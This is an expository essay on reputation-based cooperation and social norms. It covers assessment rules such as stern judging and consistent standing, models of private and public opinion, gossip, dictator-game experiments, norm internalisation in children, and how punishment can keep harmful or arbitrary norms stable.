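Nowak and Sigmund's players used a rule called image scoring, which rates donors as good if they help and bad if they refuse, whoever the recipient is. Suppose Carla refuses to help a notorious free-rider. She saves a token and he loses 5, but observers count her refusal against her, and the next donor may refuse her. She would do better to spend the token on helping him. Punishing free-riders by refusing to help them therefore creates a second free-rider problem. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites theoretical work showing that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

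Observers can avoid this problem by also considering who was refused. Modellers use the term "social norm" for a rule that assigns the donor a new reputation from her act and the recipient's standing. Such a rule is much narrower than a norm in Bicchieri's sense, so "assessment rule" is a clearer name. These are the four that modellers study most:

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
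|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched a larger set of 256 rules, in which the donor's own previous standing may also matter. They paired each rule with 16 ways of acting on reputations, for a total of 4,096 combinations. Only eight combinations kept cooperation high and resisted every rare alternative way of acting. Researchers call these the "leading eight", which include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, a donor becomes good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing one, and a good donor may refuse a bad recipient without losing her standing. They differ in how observers judge help given to the bad, and in what people in bad standing should do when they meet. According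 to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, these rules work even when the benefit of help only slightly exceeds its cost.

### How one disagreement becomes many

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of any given person. Under private assessment, people form their own opinions from what they happen to see, and they sometimes see it wrongly. Two people may then disagree about someone even though they apply the same rule.

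Suppose Ann thinks well of Dan, but Ben misheard a story about him and thinks he is bad. Both watch Carla, who can help Dan or refuse.

If Carla helps Dan and Ann and Ben use stern judging, Ann approves because she thinks Dan is good, and Ben disapproves because he thinks Dan is bad. They now disagree about Carla as well as Dan. Under simple standing, they both approve because helping is always good, so they still disagree only about Dan.

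If Carla refuses, then under both rules Ann condemns her for refusing a good man and Ben thinks she was right. Simple standing therefore stops a disagreement from spreading only when the donor helps, while under stern judging it spreads whatever she does. Under shunning, Ann and Ben would agree, because both would condemn a refusal. The problem does not arise with image scoring, because Dan's standing doesn't matter. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) suggests that image scoring might always behave very similarly under public and private assessment.

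The difference between the two rules grows quickly. Suppose each person independently thinks badly of 1% of the others. A donor and an observer will then disagree about roughly 2% of recipients. Under stern judging, each of these disagreements makes the observer think badly of the donor, so after everyone has been a donor once, about 2% of opinions are bad. This share rises to about 4%, 7% and 14% over the next three rounds, and is close to half after eight rounds in total. Under simple standing, the observer thinks badly of the donor only if the donor is the one who thinks badly of the recipient, so the share of bad opinions stays near 1% unless people make new mistakes.

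People keep making mistakes. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, derived an equation for the share of good opinions in such a population. If observers misjudge 2% of the acts they see, the share is 87.5% under simple standing and 50% under stern judging, where any one observer is as likely to think badly of a person as well of them.

### What private opinions do to cooperation

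Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations of 50 players in which helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing a given act and, if they saw it, a 5% chance of misreading it. Players could not discuss what they had seen. They could follow one of the leading eight strategies, always help or never help, and they tended to copy players with higher payoffs.

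In four of the eight simulations, including those for simple standing and stern judging, players used the leading-eight strategy less than 1% of the time and nearly always refused to help. In a fifth, they used it half the time but still refused to help, because they had come to think badly of everyone. Players used two other strategies 30% and 24% of the time. Only the strategy called consistent standing did well, with players using it 89% of the time. It differs from stern judging only when two people in bad standing meet. The donor should then help and so recover her good name, whereas under stern judging she should refuse.

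Even with consistent standing, players rarely cooperated more than 65% of the time. When everyone followed this rule and saw every act, cooperation fell below 70% once players misread more than 5% of acts. Populations always recovered from a single disagreement, but often so slowly that players made new mistakes in the meantime.

Disagreement does not explain all of these failures. Under simple standing, a player who never helps earns a good reputation whenever he refuses to help someone with a bad one, so free-riders can gain good standing by refusing one another even when all observers agree. In a population with equal numbers of the three types, the players using simple standing thought well of 31% of those who never helped. Stern judging is a clearer case of harm from disagreement, since it does very well when reputations are public.

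Murase and Hilbe later proved more generally that if people's opinions are statistically independent, no rule can make it strictly best to help the good and refuse the bad. Suppose Carla is deciding whether to help Dan and wants Ann to think well of her. Ann will judge her by Ann's opinion of Dan, but Carla knows only her own opinion and can't infer Ann's from it. She therefore gains nothing by treating the people she considers good differently from the rest. She should help everyone if a good reputation is worth more to her than what she gives up by helping, and no one if it is worth less.

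How much watching the same events correlates people's opinions depends on the rule they use to judge. Suppose everyone sees all acts and misjudges 2% of them. Under simple standing, if Ben thinks well of someone, there is about a 98% chance that Ann does too. Under stern judging the chance is only 50%, so watching the same events does not help them agree.

Simple standing can then sustain cooperation, but when errors are rare it does so only if b is less than about twice c. When Carla thinks badly of someone under this rule, there is roughly an even chance that Ann thinks well of him. If Carla refuses him, she saves c but has about a one-in-two chance of losing b when she next needs Ann's help. Refusing therefore becomes less worthwhile as b rises. If b is more than about twice c, she does better to help even people she believes are free-riders, and free-riding becomes advantageous.

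### Bringing opinions back together

Gossip makes opinions more alike. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2023) describes players who first judge one another privately and then gossip, with randomly chosen opinions about a person replacing others. Murase and Hilbe's version of the model shows that a little gossip can make stern judging stable, but that much more is needed for players to help most of the time. If b is five times c and observers misjudge 2% of acts, stern judging becomes stable once gossip has removed about 11% of the disagreements that independent observers would have, though players would then help only 56% of the time. They would help 87.5% of the time if gossip removed half the disagreements, and 97.5% if it removed nine tenths.

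These players pass on their opinions honestly. Real gossips may lie about a rival, in which case hearing more gossip could make people's opinions more alike but less accurate. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, describe two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. When information from others became unreliable, players tended to ignore it. This left them with only their own experience, which is of little use with strangers.

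Observers can also judge a donor from the donor's own perspective. Ann and Ben could both judge Carla by what she thought of Dan instead of by their own opinions of him. If she refused to help him because she believed he was a free-rider, both can approve, even though Ann thinks she was mistaken about him. Hume's observers agreed by taking up a common viewpoint, and here that viewpoint is the donor's. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* examines why people would come to judge this way. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, report that this way of judging can spread by imitation and can produce about as much cooperation as public reputations do. They also point out that it takes mental effort and that people often guess wrongly what others think. A donor can also exploit it by claiming to think badly of everyone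 she meets, so that she never has to help.

Another remedy is for observers to consider several of a person's acts and forgive some bad ones, an approach that Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) studied in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*. The researchers call it "look twice, forgive once", according to Lab Manager. Suppose an honest donor looks bad in one act out of ten because of misunderstandings. If the misunderstandings are independent, an observer who looks at two acts and forgives one will condemn her only 1% of the time. However, a free-rider who looks good in one act out of ten will now pass 19% of the time.

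Observers can also keep a score with more than two values, so that one misread act slightly lowers their opinion of someone instead of changing it from good to bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that such scores can keep cooperation through reputation stable when observers' information is imperfect. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputations and the amount of help vary continuously. In that model, how fast a population recovers from a disagreement depends mainly on how observers judge a good person who helps a bad one. Simple standing and stern judging differed on the same judgment in Ann and Ben's case, so the result of that example does not depend on dividing people only into good and bad.

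### A body that announces reputations

Radzvilavicius and colleagues modelled a more formal solution, in which a public body announces everyone's reputation. This body judges people, whereas the classification institution in Hadfield and Weingast's model judges kinds of act. It consists of one or more observers who judge separately and then combine their opinions. A strict body calls someone good only if all its members think so, while a tolerant one does so if at least one member does.

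With a suitable body, which usually needed only two members, players cooperated at high rates under all four rules in the table, even though image scoring and shunning had performed badly in earlier models. Strict bodies worked best for stern judging and simple standing, and tolerant bodies worked best for image scoring and shunning. Under the latter two rules, a person can lose her good reputation merely for refusing to help someone with a bad one, and others then refuse to help her. A tolerant body keeps this from spreading by forgiving the occasional bad mark.

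Radzvilavicius and colleagues also asked why anyone would trust such a body over her own judgment. They considered one person who follows its announcements while everyone else judges privately by stern judging. If the body is tolerant, she considers most people good and helps many who don't help her back, but the others still condemn her about half the time. She does worse than they do, so nobody copies her. If the body is strict, she considers most people bad and rarely helps, but the others condemn her no more often than before. She does better than they do, so they start to copy her. Trust in a strict body therefore spreads at first because it lets people help less without being condemned more. Cooperation rises only later, when enough people follow the same announcements.

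Once nearly everyone follows the body's judgments about who is good, anyone who goes back to her own judgment does worse. She will sometimes refuse to cooperate with someone the body has judged good, and others will then refuse to cooperate with her. This penalty makes the arrangement stable, but it also falls on someone who correctly sees that the body has made a mistake.

In this model, the body's members can make mistakes but do not take bribes, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues leave open how a group would set up the body. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) address part of this gap in *The social leverage effect*. They note that institutions themselves depend on cooperation, since people have to attend meetings and resist corruption, and they argue that concern for reputation can lead people to contribute to them. This argument avoids circularity if people can judge a few officials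 more easily than they can judge one another. But if members could not agree about whether an official had taken a bribe, the group would again face the problem of disagreement that the body was meant to solve.

### What the newest models assume

Many recent models still assume that reputations are public and take only two values. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly, as does the largest search so far, *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026). That search tested 1,048,576 combinations of an assessment rule and a way of acting, using three kinds of two-player game in which the players do best overall if both cooperate.

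A group of 1,024 combinations stood out as both highly cooperative and highly stable. All were "consistent", meaning that when the other player also follows the population's way of acting, observers approve of exactly what it prescribes. Only two of the leading eight, stern judging and consistent standing, are consistent. As errors become very rare, consistent standing is the only one of the eight that resists every rival in all three kinds of game. Stern judging fails in some games where cooperating alone is better than mutual refusal, because a player who cooperates when both players are in bad standing can earn more than one who refuses, and that way of acting then spreads.

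In one of the less attractive consistent systems, people in bad standing recover their good name by refusing to cooperate with anyone. Peña and colleagues compare it to honour cultures, in which a man who fails to answer an insult earns contempt. The system is stable in two of the three kinds of game, though not in every prisoner's dilemma, the kind that includes the donor's game.

Consistent standing ranks first both in this search and in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations with private opinions, which is good evidence in its favour. But consistency alone does not protect a rule against disagreement, because stern judging is just as consistent and collapses when opinions are private. If Carla refuses to help Dan because she thinks he is bad, she is following stern judging, but Ann will condemn her for it if Ann thinks he is good.

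The collapse of stern judging in simulations depends partly on reputations being two-valued, since a single misread act matters less when observers keep a finer score. But Murase and Hilbe's result for independent opinions also holds for graded reputations. Graded scores can therefore reduce the damage from mistakes, but something else still has to make people's opinions overlap, such as seeing the same events or talking about them.

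### What people do in experiments

Experiments support the basic idea of indirect reciprocity. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites more than a dozen studies in which people helped those who had helped others.

There is also good evidence that gossip sustains cooperation. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had people play four rounds of a public goods game. Some could send notes about their group members to those members' future partners, and some could fine group members at the usual rate, paying one token to take away three. The option to gossip raised both contributions and earnings. The option to fine reduced earnings and had no overall effect on contributions, although it raised them in the last two rounds. People who had been able to gossip were also more trusting and trustworthy in a later game.

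The motive for gossiping seems to matter, judging by the title of *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. The review *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that researchers still lack evidence about how people form reputations from imperfect and biased information, and about how gossip can support cooperation when some of it is dishonest.

Experiments offer less support for the details of the models. Researchers still disagree about which assessment rule people use. Hilbe and colleagues cite studies in which some subjects always helped, some never helped and others followed more complicated rules. Most of the models assume that everyone judges by the same rule, so they probably understate how much real people disagree. But Hilbe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which gossip changed people's beliefs and brought their later behaviour into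 line, even when they had all seen the same act. Their simulated players could not communicate, so disagreements probably lasted longer than they would among people who can talk.

An experimenter could test how disagreement spreads by telling half the observers that a recipient had helped others and the other half that he had refused, then letting them all watch a donor help that recipient. If people use stern judging, their opinions of the donor should split, but if they use simple standing, nearly all of them should approve. Letting some observers talk before they rate the donor would show how much disagreement gossip removes.

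## How shared judgment shapes what individuals want

In the reputation models, Carla helps Dan because refusing would cost her more than a token later. Other people's opinions affect her earnings, but she wants only tokens. Real people also give money to strangers who will never learn who gave it, which suggests that a group's judgment can change what its members want as well as what they get.

Suppose Ann puts her 20 tokens into the pot. She may be afraid that the others will fine her or gossip about her. She may prefer to contribute provided that others do and expect it of her, which is the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition of a norm. Or she may have internalised the norm and contribute for its own sake. In an ordinary round nobody could tell these motives apart, because Ann is playing in front of people who contribute and expect her to do the same. They lead to different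 behaviour when her circumstances change:

| Ann's motive | Nobody is watching | She learns that others have stopped contributing | She joins a group with a different norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of sanctions | Keeps her tokens | Contributes only if she still expects a fine | Does whatever the new group enforces |
| Conditional preference | Contributes if she thinks others do and expect her to | Stops | Adopts the new norm once she knows what people there do and expect |
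| Internalisation | Contributes | Contributes | Keeps to her old norm, at least at first |

The last row needs two qualifications. First, people sometimes break norms they have internalised. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a diner feels that he ought to leave a 20% tip but walks out without leaving it. Similarly, if keeping the norm is worth 10 tokens to Ann, she will break it for 12. Second, people can internalise a conditional norm, such as "contribute if others do", which is roughly what the outsiders in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment enforced. Ann would then stop contributing when the others stopped, just as she would if she had a conditional preference. Experimenters can therefore rule out fear much more easily than they can tell the other two motives apart.

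Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) point out in *Nudging with Care* that telling people what others do will change their behaviour only if their preferences depend on what others do. People carry umbrellas to stay dry, so learning whether others carry them will have no effect. Learning about other people's morals will also have no effect on people who are following their own moral convictions. Even people with conditional preferences care only about certain others. In work on sanitation in India, Bicchieri and her colleagues were surprised to find that people were influenced by family and close friends but not by neighbours.

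### Predicting generosity from other people's judgments

A norm of sharing can explain why people share only if there is evidence for the norm besides the sharing itself. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), measured the norm separately. They asked 199 people to read about someone dividing $10 with a stranger, which economists call a dictator game, and to rate each possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters could win $5 or $10, but only if their rating of a randomly chosen option matched the most common rating in their session. They therefore had a reason to report what they thought others would say, whatever their own opinions were. They only had to match each other's ratings, and a shared judgment was the obvious way to do that.

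About half the raters read a version in which the dictator starts with all $10 and can give some away. The others read a version in which both people start with $5 and the dictator can give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions, but the raters judged taking more harshly. On a scale from −1 to 1, an $8 to $2 division scored −0.44 if the dictator gave $2 and −0.67 if he took $3. An equal split scored about the same in both versions, at 0.87 and 0.93.

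Krupka and Weber then had 106 students, none of whom had seen the ratings, play the dictator in one of the two versions with real money. Each student went alone into a hallway and divided dollar bills between two envelopes, so nobody could know who had given what. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version. The share who compromised, leaving the other person between $1 and $4, was 46% in the giving version and 28% in the taking version.

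From these choices they estimated how much money an average dictator would give up for approval. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest was worth $5.66, or $2.83 per point. In the giving version, a dictator with exactly these weights values keeping all $10 at 10 − 0.80 × 2.83, or $7.74, and an equal split at 5 + 0.87 × 2.83, or $7.46, so she keeps the money. In the taking version, where keeping everything scored −0.90, keeping it all is worth $7.45 and an equal split $7.63, so she shares. Her choice changes because the shared judgment differs between the versions, while the weights she gives to money and approval stay the same.

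Anonymity makes fear of sanctions a poor explanation of this result. The raters were also not simply describing what people usually do, since 83% of them rated the equal split very appropriate in the giving version but only about one dictator in six chose it. The ratings do not seem to depend on the rater's role either. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) found no difference between the ratings of dictators, recipients and uninvolved people. Hume would have expected this from people who had corrected for their own position.

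Krupka and Weber also applied their method to data from an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Weber. Dictators in that experiment could decline to play, which let them keep the $10 without the other person learning that there had been a game. Most declined, and average giving fell by about half. Raters gave declining a score of −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing and keeping everything, although both choices leave the dictator with $10 and the other person with nothing.

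An aversion to disappointing people would explain this too, because someone who never hears of the game cannot be disappointed. *Facing expectations* reports that many dictators will give what their partner expects if the expectation expresses a reasonable hope. Recipients who start with $5 may also expect to keep it, and the same aversion would then explain the reluctance to take it. But deciding which hopes are reasonable looks like another shared judgment.

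The amount of money people would give up for approval varied more than Krupka and Weber's summary suggests. They describe a fairly stable willingness to give up roughly $5, but the estimate was $5.68 in Lazear and colleagues' data and only $2.67 in an experiment by John List. Their method is better at predicting which way behaviour will shift than exactly how much.

### When people approve of one thing and do another

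In most groups people both share and approve of sharing, so an observer cannot tell which influences a newcomer. In *Do the Right Thing* (2009), Bicchieri and Xiao separated the two influences using a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to split money with another. They led dictators to expect fairness or selfishness from others, and for some dictators, what others did conflicted with what others thought was right. In these cases, dictators' beliefs about what others did predicted their own choices. After controlling for those beliefs, beliefs about what others approved of made no significant difference.

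Someone who shares purely for its own sake should not care whether strangers do. The result therefore suggests that many of the dictators did not have an unconditional commitment to fairness, although the average could include a few people who were unaffected. The result is weaker evidence that approval doesn't matter. Bicchieri and Dimant note that people who learn that a behaviour is common tend to conclude that others approve of it, but do not conclude from approval that a behaviour is common. Information about behaviour may therefore be more persuasive partly because people also take it as a sign of approval.

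In daily life, fear of getting into trouble can produce the same pattern. People may ignore a sign against littering in a place full of rubbish because they infer from the rubbish that nobody gets into trouble for littering. A dictator in an anonymous game won't get into trouble whatever they choose, so the laboratory result is better evidence of a conditional preference than the littering behaviour is.

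Sanctions can also weaken the motives that lead people to comply. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that when day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. If parents had been punctual only out of fear, a penalty should have made them more punctual. A natural explanation is that they had felt obliged to be on time, but took the fine to change what Hadfield and Weingast would call the classification of lateness, from wrongful to permitted at a price.

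Fear can also explain the result. Parents may have worried about an angry teacher or about losing their place, and then learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by charging every late parent the same amount, but telling some that it is a penalty for letting the staff down and others that it is a fee for extra care. If obligation matters, parents who are told it is a fee should arrive later than those who are told it is a penalty.

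In the public goods game, a free-rider gains 12 tokens, so a joint fine of 18 tokens deters him even if he thinks of it as a price. But if only one player fines him 6 tokens, he may decide that this is a price worth paying. If guilt had been holding him back, the small fine could be worse than no fine.

### What children enforce and copy

Young children have had little time to learn which norms benefit them, so their behaviour is useful evidence about where the motive to follow norms comes from. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) found that children who had learned a new game protested when another player broke its rules. Such children often try to teach the offender how to play correctly. They gain nothing by doing so, and they probably would not have been penalised for keeping quiet.

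Other studies reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that children are, if anything, too ready to see norms. They can infer a rule from seeing an action once, and when left to themselves they make up rules and teach them to one another. In the United States and China, both children and adults who learned that a behaviour was common in a group thought worse of members who did otherwise. This supports the suspicion that the dictators in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment treated what others did as a guide to what was right.

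Children also copy actions that they can see are useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. If an adult taps a box twice before opening it, children will usually tap it too, and will criticise other children who don't. Chimpanzees tend to skip steps they recognise as unnecessary, though some researchers dispute that only humans over-imitate. Humans will also sometimes abandon a good solution for a worse one because their peers use it, whereas chimpanzees and orangutans stick with the first solution that works.

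A child might tap the box to please the adult or to fit in, but neither motive easily explains why she corrects another child. She seems to think the taps are part of the right way to open the box. Joseph Henrich has argued that copying unnecessary steps benefits the group despite the wasted effort, because a population that copies too much will pass on more of its skills and norms than one that copies too little.

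These studies show that people acquire norms quickly and want others to follow them, but they are weaker evidence that people internalise norms lastingly. A child who insists on one version of a game today might happily play another version with different children tomorrow. Work on promises by Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) hints at something more durable, since it suggests that people may need self-control to break a promise. If people kept promises only out of self-interest, breaking one when keeping it did not benefit them should take no effort. The details of this research remain unsettled.

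People who change groups would be especially informative, but they are hard to study for this purpose. They choose where to go, often because they already like how people live there, and they face new sanctions as soon as they arrive. Female chimpanzees also change groups. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, where some groups crack nuts with stone tools and their neighbours use wooden ones, females who move between these groups adopt the local tool even when it works less well. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether this is conformity, simple imitation of high-ranking animals or something closer to a norm, and many researchers doubt that it is a norm.

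### A system for norms, or general learning

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich (2007) proposed that people are born with two mental mechanisms for handling norms. The acquisition mechanism detects signs of a norm and infers its content. The execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when and to whom it applies, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. The mechanisms are the same everywhere, but people learn the norms themselves from their community, which would explain why every known society has norms and why those norms differ so much.

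On Sripada and Stich's account, a person has internalised a norm when it has entered her database, and the system then automatically motivates her to follow it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to disgust, since someone whose disgust system has marked a food as contaminated needs no further reason to avoid it. On their account, the resulting motive can be strong enough to override self-preservation, as with suicide bombers.

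Sripada and Stich's account assumes too readily that people who learn a norm will want to follow it. A tourist can learn that her hosts never eat with the left hand, recognise when the rule applies and feel no wish to follow it once she is home. Sripada and Stich need to explain why only some known norms enter the database. They also need to account for Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators, perhaps by allowing stored norms to include conditions about what others do.

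Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich (2011) offered an evolutionary reason why people might have a psychology dedicated to norms. Neighbouring groups in the same environment can have quite different norms. Some cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in house-building and rituals. A person who quickly learned the local rules could join in her group's shared activities and avoid punishment. Theorists in this tradition think people therefore evolved to copy the majority and prestigious people. There is some evidence that people remember information about norms better than other information about behaviour.

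However, people can learn rules quickly without internalising them, and follow a norm only when they benefit from doing so. Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017) used a computational model to explore which selective forces could have led people to internalise norms anyway. The public goods game suggests what these forces might be. Suppose Ann free-rides only when she believes that nobody will find out. If she is right, she gains 12 tokens. If she is wrong, she also pays a joint fine of 18 and ends up 6 worse off. She profits overall if she is right more than a third of the time. But if the group excludes free-riders, and exclusion costs her 120 tokens of future cooperation, she has to be right more than nine times in ten. Few people can predict that reliably whether they will be caught, and someone who has internalised the norm never takes the risk.

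By this reasoning, internalising norms is an advantage where groups punish severely and breaches are hard to hide. It is a disadvantage where nobody punishes, because internalisers then contribute while others benefit without contributing. So although internalised norms can keep people cooperating when no one is watching, they probably could not have evolved this way in groups that never monitored their members.

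The psychologist Celia Heyes (2024) doubts that people inherit a system specifically for norms. She argues that young children follow norms through the same general learning that lets them pick up any regularity or reward. Later they usually learn to think and talk explicitly about what is permitted, a skill she compares to reading. People learn to read from others, using general abilities, and the skill then becomes specialised even though nobody inherits a mechanism for it.

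Children in different cultures begin to take part in normative behaviour at about the same early age, often without instruction, which seems to favour an inherited system. But Heyes can reply that general learning also matures at a similar age everywhere. Her account fits particularly well with the finding that children who understand normative language better at 18 months tend to enforce norms more a year later. Words such as "must" and "allowed" may help to build the skill, though children who learn more quickly might do better at both.

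No experiment has settled the dispute, and both sides can accept that children come to enforce norms without reward. They disagree about how much a group could change by teaching its children differently. If Heyes is right, different teaching might alter how children think about rules in general, while on Sripada and Stich's account it could alter only which rules they learn.

### Whether preferences come from shared judgment

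Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that shared judgments fundamentally shape whatever is in people's heads. She objects to treating preferences as already there for engineers to extract, as preference-based training of AI systems does. A stronger claim, close to hers, is that preferences result from shared judgment and never contribute to it.

A good deal of evidence suggests that shared judgment shapes what individuals want. Krupka and Weber's dictators valued the same $8 differently depending on whether they got it by giving or taking, and the difference followed other people's judgments. Children come to care about tapping a box even when the taps serve no purpose. Age and income did little to explain why the populations Henrich and colleagues studied punished so differently, so local norms may explain more of the variation.

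Joseph Henrich and his collaborators make a similar case on a historical scale. They argue that the Roman Catholic Church's bans on cousin marriage and polygamy weakened the clans that had organised much of social life. In their account, people then came to rely on norms of individual choice and impartial treatment, and their psychology became more individualistic over generations. The strength of kinship institutions correlates with measures of individualism and with how much people conform in experiments, but these correlations cannot show which came first or rule out other differences between the societies as the explanation.

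Hadfield's own example of how fast judgments can change is mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic. This example is awkward for the strong claim, because many people wore masks to avoid getting ill, which no community had to teach them to want.

Many other wants also come before norms. Babies want food before they know any rule about sharing it. The public goods game is a problem only because players want tokens, so the norm of contributing cannot be what tempts players to keep them. In Krupka and Weber's calculation, shared judgment supplies the ratings, but how much a person cares about money and about approval is a separate input. Someone who doesn't care about approval keeps the $10 in every version.

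People evidently differ in these weights. In the giving version, 16 of the 52 dictators gave nothing, 24 gave between $1 and $4, and 12 gave half or more. All were students at the same university who received the same instructions and presumably faced much the same norm. Because each made only one decision, the differences could reflect lasting traits or passing moods, and the same people would have to play again weeks later to settle which. But if shared judgment fully determined what people want, their giving should have varied less.

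Dissent is even harder to explain. Bicchieri and Dimant observe that many Muslim women wear the veil proudly as a sign of religious identity, while others in strict countries may wear it only because the penalties are severe. If the community's judgment had made the second group want to wear the veil, the penalties would be unnecessary. Bicchieri and Dimant also warn that people who enjoy a behaviour will reinterpret information about norms so they can continue it. These people still want to do it despite the shared judgment.

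A defender of the strong claim can answer that dissenters get their standards from somewhere else, such as a religious minority, a foreign book or a circle of friends, and sometimes they do. But unless she can name the source beforehand, she can explain any preference this way, and no evidence can test her claim.

Hadfield's earlier work with Weingast is also hard to reconcile with the idea that influence runs only from shared judgments to private ones. In their model, buyers enforce the common classification only if it protects enough of what they privately care about, so private judgments limit which shared judgments can last. Those private judgments could themselves come from older norms, but at any given moment private and shared judgments influence each other.

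A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. Shared judgment supplies much of what people want and changes how much an option is worth to them, even when nobody is watching. It acts on desires it did not create and on a concern for approval that varies from person to person. When Hadfield's audience asked whether each individual carries a model of the shared norms that engineers could extract, she agreed, but said that the norms keep changing and the extracted model would not. Her reply depends only on the weaker claim. Someone with an accurate record of how students divide $10 when they have to give would still mispredict what they do when they have to take.

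## Arbitrary and harmful norms

Suppose the four players have no common pot, only a rule that each must burn 5 of her 20 tokens at the start of every round. Everyone ends with 15 tokens and nobody benefits. If Ben keeps his 5 tokens, the other three each spend 2 to fine him 6, so he loses 18 tokens to save 5. If Ann refuses to join in, she saves 2 tokens, but the other two then fine her a total of 12 for failing to punish. Once everyone expects these fines, no one can gain by breaking the rule or by letting someone else break it. Nobody does either, so the players spend almost nothing on fines.

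Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise behaviour whether or not the behaviour benefits anyone. A person follows a rule if the sanction she expects for breaking it is worse for her than complying. That comparison leaves out how her compliance affects others, so the fines that make people contribute can equally make them destroy tokens.

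The result depends on people also punishing those who fail to punish. Otherwise, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, the second free-rider problem keeps punishers to a modest share of the group, even if punishing for private gain makes them more common at first. The players must also have no better alternative to staying. Ann would leave if she could keep all 20 tokens, so wasteful rules are most stable where leaving means giving up one's family or village.

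### Competition between groups

Punishment alone does not explain why rules against free-riding are much more common than rules about burning money. A common answer is that groups compete. A group whose members earn 32 tokens each may outgrow or conquer a group whose members earn 15, or attract people from it. The poorer group may also copy the richer group's rule.

Biologists have long been wary of such explanations, because free-riders do better than contributors inside each group. Punishment changes this, and it also keeps groups different from one another, since someone who moves from the token-burners to the contributors soon learns to contribute. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) added in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that punishers are at only a small disadvantage when free-riders are rare. In the public goods game, a free-rider always earns 20 tokens more per round than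 a contributor in the same group. A contributor who punishes earns 2 tokens less than one who doesn't, but only in rounds when someone free-rides. If that happens once in 50 rounds, she loses an average of 0.04 tokens per round, which even weak competition between groups could make up for.

However, a harmful norm could last for centuries before weak competition eliminates it. Suppose one village in a hundred has the better rule, and the ratio of villages with the better rule to those with the worse one grows by 10% per generation. Half the villages would have the better rule after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. At 50% per generation, it would still take nearly 300 years. Imitation can be much faster than conquest, but only if people can tell which of their neighbours' many customs made those neighbours rich.

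Critics deny that competition between groups is needed. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) challenges the standard analyses, which seem to show that punishment alone cannot solve the problem. For example, punishers could benefit directly if the people they fine start contributing. This would also explain why people punish free-riding in particular, since Ann gains nothing by making Ben burn his tokens.

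Part of the disagreement is about the definition of group selection. Richerson (2003) and his co-authors follow the biologist George Price, who used the term whenever heritable differences between units above the level of the individual affect which of them spread. This definition covers customs as well as genes, and spread by copying as well as by conquest. The rest of the disagreement is about how much of human cooperation such differences explain. Neither side's account implies that a surviving norm must be useful.

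### What useless rules reveal

The Awá are hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. They shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it.

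Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call such requirements silly rules, meaning that people enforce them although following them brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. These rules can still matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Hadfield-Menell et al. argue that silly rules also give people information about how reliably their group enforces its important rules.

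The model pairs a potential victim with a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule if not. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, and anyone can leave permanently and receive 0 from then on. Ignoring what punishers lose by punishing, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the group are punishers.

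Members estimate the share of punishers in their group by keeping a tally. Someone who starts as if she had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers puts the share at 60%, and seeing one more non-punisher lowers her estimate only to 59%. Someone who starts with a tally of 1.2 and 0.8 also puts it at 60%, but seeing a single non-punisher lowers her estimate to 40%, so she may leave a group that is worth staying in.

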